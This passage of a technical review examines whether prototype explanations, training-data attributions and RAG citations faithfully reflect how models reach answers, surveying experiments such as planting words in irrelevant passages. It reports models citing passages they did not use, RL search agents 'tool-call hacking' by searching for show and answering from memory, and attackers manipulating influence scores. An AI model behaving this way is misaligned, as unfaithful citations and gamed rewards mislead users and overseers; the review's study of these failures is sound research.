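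When a model has fewer prototypes to draw on, the ones it displays can account for more of its calculation. Le and colleagues describe work by Nicolson and colleagues, who adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They removed small weights until four displayed prototypes accounted for about 80% of the model's reasoning on average. The number of prototypes can only be cut so far, because a model with few prototypes has fewer ways to tell similar classes apart.

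*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on models of this kind and describes several ways other researchers have tried to make the matches easier to interpret. Some models show several patches for each prototype so that users can look for what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from other features, which would help with the blue birds, though shape and texture remain mixed together. In other projects, people inspect the prototypes and remove those that represent the background. This works only if they can tell what a prototype represents, so an ambiguous one can pass inspection.

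*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, which replaces square patches with regions that the model learns to outline, such as a car's lights or fenders. These regions are easier to recognise than arbitrary squares. But PCMNet's final score also uses features from outside them, so the prototypes alone do not account for its predictions.

PIP-Net doesn't copy its prototypes from training patches, so it has no projection step in which an attacker could swap in car parts. Training uses two altered versions of the same photograph and rewards the model for finding the same prototypes in both, which should tie each prototype to something that persists when appearance changes. The model gives each prototype a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values with weights that are never negative. However, no picture corresponds exactly to a prototype. Developers illustrate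 each one afterwards with the patches that activate it most, and the result depends on which pictures they search.

PIP-Net's designers also intended it to abstain when it finds none of its prototypes in an image. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behaviour when they trained PIP-Net models on skin lesions and bone X-rays and then gave them photographs of birds. The models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar and never abstained.

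Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Such a model first scores a list of named features, which for birds might include "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the species from those scores. In the original design, people label the features in the training data. The model has no stored patches to swap, and if it uses one of the listed features as a shortcut, the feature's name at least identifies the shortcut.

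But labelling is expensive, and newer versions that generate the feature list automatically give attackers something to manipulate again. Baniecki and Biecek's case for these models is also largely conceptual, since their experiments covered only prototype models. A label shows what the developers wanted a score to measure, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the score responds to that feature or to something that usually appears with it.

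### Tests with users and clinicians

The largest test of prototype explanations with people is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which had nearly 1,000 participants. It covered ProtoPNet, a related model, ProtoTree, that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and two methods that highlight parts of the picture. Explanations led participants to trust predictions, including wrong ones, and did not give them enough help to tell wrong predictions from correct ones. The study also found that people's judgments of similarity differed from the computed scores. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

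*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) objects to how the study presented the models. The study asked participants for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although the models compare all classes at once and rely on those scores. Participants might have done better if they had seen the scores, because they could at least have told strong matches from weak ones. But the penguin example suggests that the scores of the top matches would not always have been enough.

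Medical applications make such tests more pressing, and they remain rare. Le and colleagues found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, up to November 2026, and analysed 101 in detail. Many of these use prototypes only inside the model, for example to learn from few labelled scans. Just 26 give users explanations, 20 of them with parts of images and six with whole cases. Four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful, and two test them with people. The others typically show a few hand-picked images or check whether the highlighted areas overlap with lesions that experts have marked. (The selection favours new designs, so these numbers describe what researchers propose and not what hospitals use.)

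Le and colleagues recommend five levels of evaluation, each with its own question:

1. If the model also uses information other than prototypes, how much does the prediction change when the prototype part is off?
2. Does removing the highlighted region lower the prototype's similarity score?
3. Does removing the prototype change the prediction?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
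5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

PCMNet would need the test at level 1. Levels 2 and 3 are removal tests that together check both links claimed in a prototype explanation, from the region to the prototype and from the prototype to the answer. None of the 26 studies checks both. Gautam and colleagues changed the pixels that a prototype's heatmap marked as unimportant and measured the effect on the prototype's score. The other three studies of faithfulness measured only whether the prediction changed. A lung prototype could pass that kind of prediction test and still respond to a text marker at the edge of the X-ray, outside the area it highlights.

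Only Nicolson and colleagues reached level 5. Ten clinicians estimated the age of pregnancies from ultrasound images, first on their own, then with the model's predictions, and then with its explanations as well. The predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations did not significantly reduce it further, and some clinicians did worse with them. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted the model or relied on it. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, four prototypes covered most of this model's reasoning, so the clinicians saw a fuller account of the calculation than most prototype displays provide.

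## Similar past cases and training examples as explanations

Some systems that show similar past cases also use them to compute the output, much as ProtoPNet uses its prototypes. Others compute the output without the cases and look them up afterwards, though the two kinds of display can look identical.

### Neighbours that enter the calculation

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that consults stored text for every word it predicts. An ordinary language model first reads a large collection of text. For each word, the system stores the model's embedding of the preceding text together with the word itself. To predict a new word, it finds the 1,024 stored passages whose embeddings lie closest to the current text. Each passage votes for the word that followed it, with a weight that shrinks exponentially as the distance grows.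 The final probability of a word y after a text x is

p(y | x) = λ · p_neighbours(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_base(y | x)

where p_neighbours is the weighted vote, p_base is the ordinary model's own probability, and λ sets the neighbours' share. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, a share of 0.25 worked best. The neighbours made the model clearly better at predicting text, especially names, facts and other rare patterns.

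Suppose the neighbours give the word "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.6. The result is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.675.

The neighbours raised the probability, so showing them as part of the calculation would be faithful. But "Paris" would still have been the most likely word without them, at 0.6, because no other word could have had more than 0.4. If the base model had instead given "Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.5, "Paris" would have ended up with 0.45 and "Lyon" with at most 0.4, so the neighbours would have decided the answer. A user who saw only the neighbours could not tell whether they had decided the answer.

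A display also has room for only a few of the 1,024 neighbours, and how much this matters varies from word to word. One test sentence described a New Zealand rugby team's "impact on the", and the next word was "development". A single stored passage about the same team carried 99.8% of the vote for that word, to which the base model gave only 12.4%. Showing that passage would account for almost everything the neighbours contributed. In a description of a mushroom, by contrast, the four closest passages carried between 1.8% and 3.1% of the vote each, and four different words followed them. The closest one, about a morel, pointed to the right word, "develops", but 97% of the vote went to other words. (Khandelwal and colleagues picked these examples because the neighbours did better than the base model.)

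### Neighbours looked up afterwards

A typical skin-lesion classifier computes its diagnosis using only the image and its parameters. If a separate search then finds earlier lesions with similar embeddings, deleting them from the archive would not change the diagnosis. Those lesions could have affected it only through training, and some may never have been in the training data. In one experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on a small part of Wikipedia and let it retrieve passages from a collection 30 times larger, so most of the passages it could retrieve had not been used in training.

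Even a close neighbour from the training data may have had little effect on the model's output. If the data contain fifty near-copies of a lesion, the search will show one of them, but training without that one would produce almost the same model. Closeness in the embedding means the model represents two cases similarly, but it doesn't measure what the model would have done if it hadn't been trained on one of them.

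Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures of how well a displayed case, or any other explanation, accounts for a model's predictions. Write f(x) for the prediction on an input x and e(x) for the explanation. For another input x′ from the same population,

consistency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′ )

Consistency compares inputs that receive the same explanation. Sufficiency also covers inputs that the explanation fits but that the system explained differently. If a system explains the label "savannah" by the zebra in a photograph, then other photographs with zebras should get the same label, even one whose label the system explains by a baobab tree.

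Suppose the lesion program shows archive case 17 for 40 new lesions and calls 36 of them benign and four malignant. The consistency of case 17 is 90% for a benign prediction and 10% for a malignant one. Sufficiency requires a rule for when case 17 applies to a lesion, such as the lesion being within a fixed distance of it. If 100 lesions meet the rule and the program calls 70 of them benign, the sufficiency for a benign prediction is 70%.

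Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency and sufficiency for methods that explain a movie-review classifier by highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, compared with 0.37 and 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting the whole review has a true value of 1 on both measures, but it scored zero because the estimate needs explanations that recur and no two reviews were the same. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect method from one that scores 0.5. A search through a large archive has the same problem if nearly every new lesion has a different nearest case.

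The scores also depend on who the users are. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, a different explanation method was the most consistent in each.

High consistency scores don't establish that the displayed cases influenced the predictions. A program could show one fixed photograph with every benign prediction and another with every malignant one. It would be perfectly consistent even if the photographs had no effect on any diagnosis.

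### Estimating what a training example did

The direct way to find out what a training example did is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example costs far too much, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for how the loss on a test input, a measure of the model's error, changes as a training example z gains weight:

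influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would move if z counted slightly more in training, and ∇L(test) converts that movement into a change in the test loss. A negative result means z helped with the test input. Deleting one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n.

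Closeness and influence differ in logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The formula for a training example's influence multiplies a kind of similarity between that example and the new input by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. Suppose one earlier lesion is nearly identical to the new one, and the model gives its wrong label a probability of 1%. Another is only a tenth as similar, but the model gives its wrong label a probability of 80%. The second lesion has eight times the influence of the first (0.1 × 0.8 against 1 × 0.01), although a neighbour search would show the first.

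In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 ways of choosing a training example to show, using six datasets of images, text and tables. Their randomisation test ranks the training examples for the trained model and again for an untrained copy with random parameters. If the two rankings are similar, the method largely ignores what the model learned. The same-class test checks whether the top example belongs to the class the model predicted. For the subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups, trained a model to predict the group, and checked whether the top example for a cat was another cat rather than, say, a frog from the same group.

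| Method of choosing the example | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance across all hidden layers | Failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions did badly because their scores grow with the length of the gradient. A few training examples with very long gradients ranked highest for many inputs, whatever the input's class. Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing only the angle between gradients, which removes this effect.

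But the two class tests are meant to measure plausibility. Users will distrust a program that justifies labelling an image "cat" by showing a similar picture of a dog, even though that picture may have affected how the model classifies cats. The low scores therefore don't prove that influence functions measure influence incorrectly. The angle method also has a built-in advantage on the class tests, because each gradient depends on the example's label and gradients from the same class tend to point the same way. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and a method can pass it by depending on the trained model in any way.

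### What happens when researchers change the data

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss has no single lowest point, and developers often stop training early. The matrix H is also too large to compute for a big model (with a billion parameters, it would have 10¹⁸ entries), so researchers approximate it. Zhu and Cangelosi note that earlier studies found discrepancies between the estimates and the results of actual retraining.

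Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the predictions on four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters. They scored each fine-tuning example by how much it should encourage a model to decline questions that have no answer. One example with a helpful score asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer pointed out that she is fictional. They retrained the models after either deleting the 2.5% of examples with the most helpful scores or doubling their weight, and did the same with the 2.5% with the most harmful scores. The effects were weak, varied between models and did not reliably exceed those of changing random examples. Some went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

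They found the same problem when they tested whether a seven-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench. Doubling the weight of examples that should have weakened refusals instead raised the score slightly, to 0.863, and doubling the weight of those that should have strengthened refusals lowered it slightly, to 0.816.

Rewriting the answers had much larger effects. Luo and colleagues kept the questions from the supposedly helpful examples but replaced the answers with ones that discouraged refusal. The HarmBench score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they did the same to random examples. So the scores used to choose the examples helped identify where new answers could change the model's behaviour, but were poor measures of what the original answers had contributed.

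Rosser and Lee reported similar results in July 2026 in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried many standard methods for finding the training examples behind behaviours such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples these methods found and retraining often had very little effect on the behaviour.

This may be because the remaining data teach the same behaviour, so the deleted examples, like the neighbours that voted for "Paris", were used but not needed. These experiments also changed many examples at once and measured general behaviour, so they don't directly test an explanation of a single answer. Still, naming a training example as the reason for an answer suggests that the answer would have been different without it, and the scores alone don't justify that conclusion.

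### Influence scores made to order

Someone who controls training can also choose which examples appear influential. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) consider a company that pays data suppliers according to the influence of their data. The person who trains the model colludes with a supplier and adjusts the model until that supplier's data rank near the top. The trainer leaves the data unchanged and calculates the scores honestly.

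Yadav and colleagues tested this on three image collections. They used ResNet50, a standard network, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a logistic regression model on those numbers. For each collection, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to make each one the most influential, measured over a whole test set. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most three percentage points, they succeeded for 64% of the images from CIFAR10, 74% from Caltech-101 and 88% from Oxford-IIIT Pet. Without that limit, the rates were 90%, 85% and 94%, and accuracy fell by 3.8 to 5.7 points. Giving the chosen image more weight in training never made it the most influential. They also prove that some images can't be the most influential under any logistic regression model.

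An even simpler attack multiplies all the model's parameters by the same positive number. The predicted classes stay the same, but the probabilities used in the influence formula become more extreme. Suppose the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.27 for one training example and 0.73 for another. After multiplication by five, these become about 0.007 and 0.993. In this part of the formula, the second example's weight rises from 2.7 times the first's to about 150 times. Yadav and colleagues applied the attack to a method that uses influence scores to train fairer models. The attack changed the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions by up to 16%, with similar accuracy.

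Inventing the scores outright would be riskier, because an auditor who can supply test inputs could detect this. To catch a manipulated model, Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of honest training, or a check that the parameters minimise the training loss. They did not test large models. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied a different setting, where several organisations train a model together. They found that one participant could inflate its measured contribution by adding small batches of synthetic data, without reducing the model's accuracy.

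### Training text that matches the output

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that works at the scale of a modern language model. The tool, available on the Allen Institute for AI's public chat site, searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models for exact matches with an answer. For one model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents totalling 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The search starts only after the model has finished writing.

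The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those with the rarest combinations of tokens, about 23 for an answer of average length. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It then ranks all the documents by how well they match the user's question and the whole answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds. On 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top document to be on topic 63% of the time.

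Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the matching documents as having caused the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. A match establishes that the words were in the training data. They suggest using it as a starting point for checking the output. When a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, a user can open a matching page and judge its source and context. They describe the method as relying on the heuristic that similar training text is likely to be influential, but they do not test this heuristic.

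The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) overstates what OLMoTrace does when it describes the tool as allowing the "identification and attribution of memorised content". In the survey's own example, a model wrote that Celine Dion's career took off when she won the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest, and the tool matched "Her career took off when she won the 1988" separately from "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". If any training document had contained the whole sentence, the tool would have returned it as one match. The first fragment could have come from a page about someone else, such as a tennis player.

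Exact matching also favours documents that agree with the answer. If a model gives a wrong date that appears on ten pages, while a thousand others give the right one, the tool will find those ten. Even though the training data are open to everyone in this case, a user who looks only at the matches would get the wrong idea of what the data contain.

The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested it on code with renamed variables and functions.

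In these 2026 tests, the method did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Every changed name breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many other programs. So when a model copies code and renames the variables, the true source can appear far down the list.

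## A question-answering system that cites passages it did not use

OLMoTrace's developers tell users not to treat its matches as citations. A numbered link after a sentence in a search assistant's answer, however, implies that the sentence came from the linked page. Researchers have tested whether this is true by altering the passages a model reads and recording what happens to its answers and citations.

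### When a citation is faithful

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues require that the system retrieved the cited document and that the document both supports the claim and influenced it. Most evaluations of citations check only for support.

In one version of their Berlin example, the system retrieves one document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another stating that Bonn no longer is. Citing the first document is faithful if the model used it to produce the answer, and post-rationalised if the model relied on what it had learned in training. If the model inferred the answer from the Bonn document and cited that document, the citation would not support the answer.

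Whether the model used the document hardly matters to someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital. It matters more when readers can't easily check that the document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and readers may have to rely on the reputation of the source. A doctor who sees a clinical guideline cited will probably assume that the advice follows the guideline, including its exceptions.

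The definition leads to two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues ran only the second test. They considered the first too hard to interpret, because a model that gives the same answer after the change may have switched from the document to its memory.

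### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

What citations can show is limited by when the system adds them. Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the documentation for its language models, describes two modes for applications that display an answer as the model writes it. In the default mode, called "accurate", the model finishes its answer and then attaches citations to parts of it. The name refers to how precisely the citations line up with the text. In "fast" mode, the model inserts citations as it writes, and according to Cohere each one appears when the model uses the source.

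In both modes, the model reads the documents before it starts writing, so even a citation added at the end can name a document that influenced the answer. But neither mode guarantees that the cited document did influence it.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly using the same eight-billion-parameter model. They measured how well the citations matched a reference list (correctness) and how much of that list they included (coverage). On ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, the most advanced method for citing afterwards reached 42% correctness and 75% coverage, compared with 21% and 37% for citing while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing had higher correctness than citing afterwards (94% versus 75%) but lower coverage (27% versus 74%).

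Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after answering for most high-stakes uses. Their metrics favour this approach partly because they don't measure whether a source influenced the answer. In the FEVER tests of this approach, the system received a finished statement and had to find a source for it, so the source could not have influenced the statement. Such a citation is acceptable if readers use it to check the claim, but misleading if they think the claim came from that source.

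### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it 1,444 real questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, each with five short Wikipedia passages. Command R+ first lists the relevant passages, then lists those it will cite, writes a complete answer without citations, and only then writes a version with citations.

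One of the questions asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The test had four steps:

1. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Command R+ answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for "Carl Weathers".

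It did, alongside the two passages it had cited before. The researchers repeated the test with three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the words | Tests | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage | Share of reappearing statements | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
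| Passage the model cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The percentages that Wallat and colleagues report cover only the tests in which the original statement reappeared. They discarded the others because a changed answer might mean that the model had drawn on different information. The last column includes the discarded tests as cases where the model did not cite the altered passage.

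The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the test supports. The 57% is the share of altered passages that Command R+ cited. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

The test also assumes that the altered passages don't contain the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which Command R+ had cited an altered passage and asked the question again with only that passage available. The model reproduced the statement in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 41% when it was given all the passages it had originally cited for the statement. They had expected a rate near zero for the altered passages and a higher one for the original passages. They conclude that most of the altered passages don't contain the claim, but the planted words may sometimes work as a hint, much like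 the cues researchers add to questions in hint tests. If so, the altered passage influenced the second answer.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to measure this. They ran the test with and without the planted words and subtracted:

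attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them)

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and ran the model again. A program found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence and checked its citation.

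When the researchers asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the encyclopedia article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages and supported the claim.

In this version of the test, the control rate has to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that claim. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate, which was 14.0% on NaturalQuestions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, but the study cannot show which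 difference explains its low rate.

When the researchers planted the words in a passage from another question, the control rate was 0.2%, or 17 of 7,625 tests across all the models in the study. It could have been higher, because an out-of-place passage might attract citations on its own.

The control made a large difference when the model already cited the altered passage for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted citations of that passage anywhere in the answer, the raw rates were 79 to 90%. But the model had cited all of these passages before the planting, so the control rate was 100%, and planting the words had reduced citations by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had planted, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rate was 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for citations of the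 same statement, so counting citations elsewhere in the answer doesn't account for their 55%.

It would be a mistake to read 14% as a corrected version of 57%. The subtraction did not lower the 14%, since the control rate was zero, and the two studies differ in several other ways:

- **Which tests count.** The 57% leaves out tests in which the statement did not reappear, and drops to 39% with them included. Khan and Bhuyan kept every claim. They found that the four words returned in 60 to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, so their return shows only that the model repeated itself.
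- **How many citations the model can give.** Command R+ cites about three of its five passages for each statement, so the altered passage can simply join the list. Qwen had to choose one, so the altered passage had to replace the original.
- **Where the words went.** Wallat and colleagues used passages that Command R+ had itself judged relevant. Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim.

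The models, the search methods and the planted words also differed. The two figures therefore can't show which model cites more faithfully.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Some developers use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train models to search, read and answer. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such search agents, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the altered passage.

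| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was reliably better than the original model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. They would probably have noticed if training had halved the rate on NaturalQuestions, but could have missed a fall from 14% to 10%.

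This result is consistent with the reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct. But the agents normally run their own searches, and here they were given five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

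Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, argue that such rewards can even teach agents to search for show. A typical reward is

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

where R_format checks that the agent writes its search calls correctly, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. An agent can score full marks by issuing a well-formed search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking.

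Their alternative makes the agent state after each search whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. The agent earns one reward if the statement has the right format and names real results, but it could earn this by naming any result. So when the agent calls a result helpful, it also earns a reward that is larger if damaging that result makes the agent less likely to call it helpful. This ties the agent's judgement to the evidence, though the answer could still come from memory. A further reward for agreement between the answer and the evidence doesn't rule this out, because a post-rationalised answer also agrees with its source.

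Khan and Bhuyan suggest training models with the planting test, penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn only to ignore stray fragments there. Its citations would then pass the test without becoming better evidence of what it had used.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a question, with instructions to cite the document only if it had used it. In their example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. They ran each question a second time with an unrelated fact in place of the relevant document.

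Their method, activation patching, copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other. If copying the numbers at one place makes the model more likely to cite, that place helps to control citing. They measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

score = (patched run − unrelated run) / (relevant run − unrelated run)

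A score of 1 means that the copied numbers fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means they had no effect.

The decision to cite appears to begin with a match between names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and information about it passes to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the model's internal numbers at "Uganda" in the question could switch citing on or off, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one of them, an attention head (a component that moves information between words), removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, though no single head could restore most of it. Later layers raise the score of the citation's opening bracket.

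When van Dort and Heuss strengthened these components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers barely changed. Weakening a set of them to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, where a question requires several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

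van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide what to cite in a process that runs alongside answering and does not depend on it. As evidence, they report that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citing. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. On HotpotQA, strengthening the citing components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests some connection.

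The design also makes it hard to tell how shallow the matching is. The unrelated documents were generally about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to identify the relevant one. Testing a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have shown whether the model checks anything beyond the name. The study tested one model and mostly gave it one short document at a time.

Still, name matching could help explain why planting works better in some passages than in others. The Batman summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, who are both named in the question, before the researchers added Ledger's name. In both planting studies, planting words in retrieved passages, which tend to share names with the question, led to more citations than planting them in random passages.

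### What a moved citation shows about the original

The model almost certainly did not get its answer from the Batman cartoon it cited in the second run, because it had given the same answer before the summary contained Ledger's name. Its original citation may still have been faithful. The model could have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and cited that article, then been misled by matching words in the second run. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, but they did not check this.

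The inference is even weaker for Command R+. In the Apollo Creed example, it kept its original citations and added the altered passage. This shows that it cites too readily, but it is not evidence that the model answered without using the first two passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because they had told the model to use only the passages and the altered one contained the words of the claim. They did not examine individual cases to see how often this explanation fits.

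If planted words move the citation, the model can choose its citations by wording. This often leads to the right passage, because the passage that contains the answer usually shares words with it. But matching by wording would pick the same passage whether the model used it or answered from memory, so a reader can't tell from the citation which happened. A citation that stays in place doesn't establish faithfulness either, because the model could answer from memory and then look for a passage that supports the answer, ignoring the planted words.

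In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly where an answer came from. They find a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it gives the false number, and that it answered from memory if it repeats the original. For instance, after they changed the date in every passage about the first iPhone, a model answered that Apple released it in 1967.

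They tested six models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. On their main dataset, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this measure, including 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main planting test. The four larger models cited passages for between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. When asked about *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model answered with the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952.

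These rates and those from the planting tests measure different failures. Replacing a number tests whether the answer depends on the passages, and planting words tests whether the model will cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose citing seems to rely on matching names, followed the edited passages for 84% of claims. When it also gave a citation for these claims, it usually cited a passage containing the new number. So even if it cites by a shallow method, most of its citations in this test accompanied answers that depended on the passages.

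Abbas and colleagues also ran support checks, using four models that judge whether a passage implies a claim. These models did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, but in these tests the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number given in the answer. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the result also reflects how poorly the checking models compare numbers.

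The number test is easy to get wrong. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how believable the false date is. It was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the original passage, where nothing looked wrong.

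The opposite error is also possible. For 220 of the claims, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could produce the original number without any passages, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of these. The passages could override its memory in those 191 cases, but it might have given the original answer without them.

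## Measuring which sources an answer depended on

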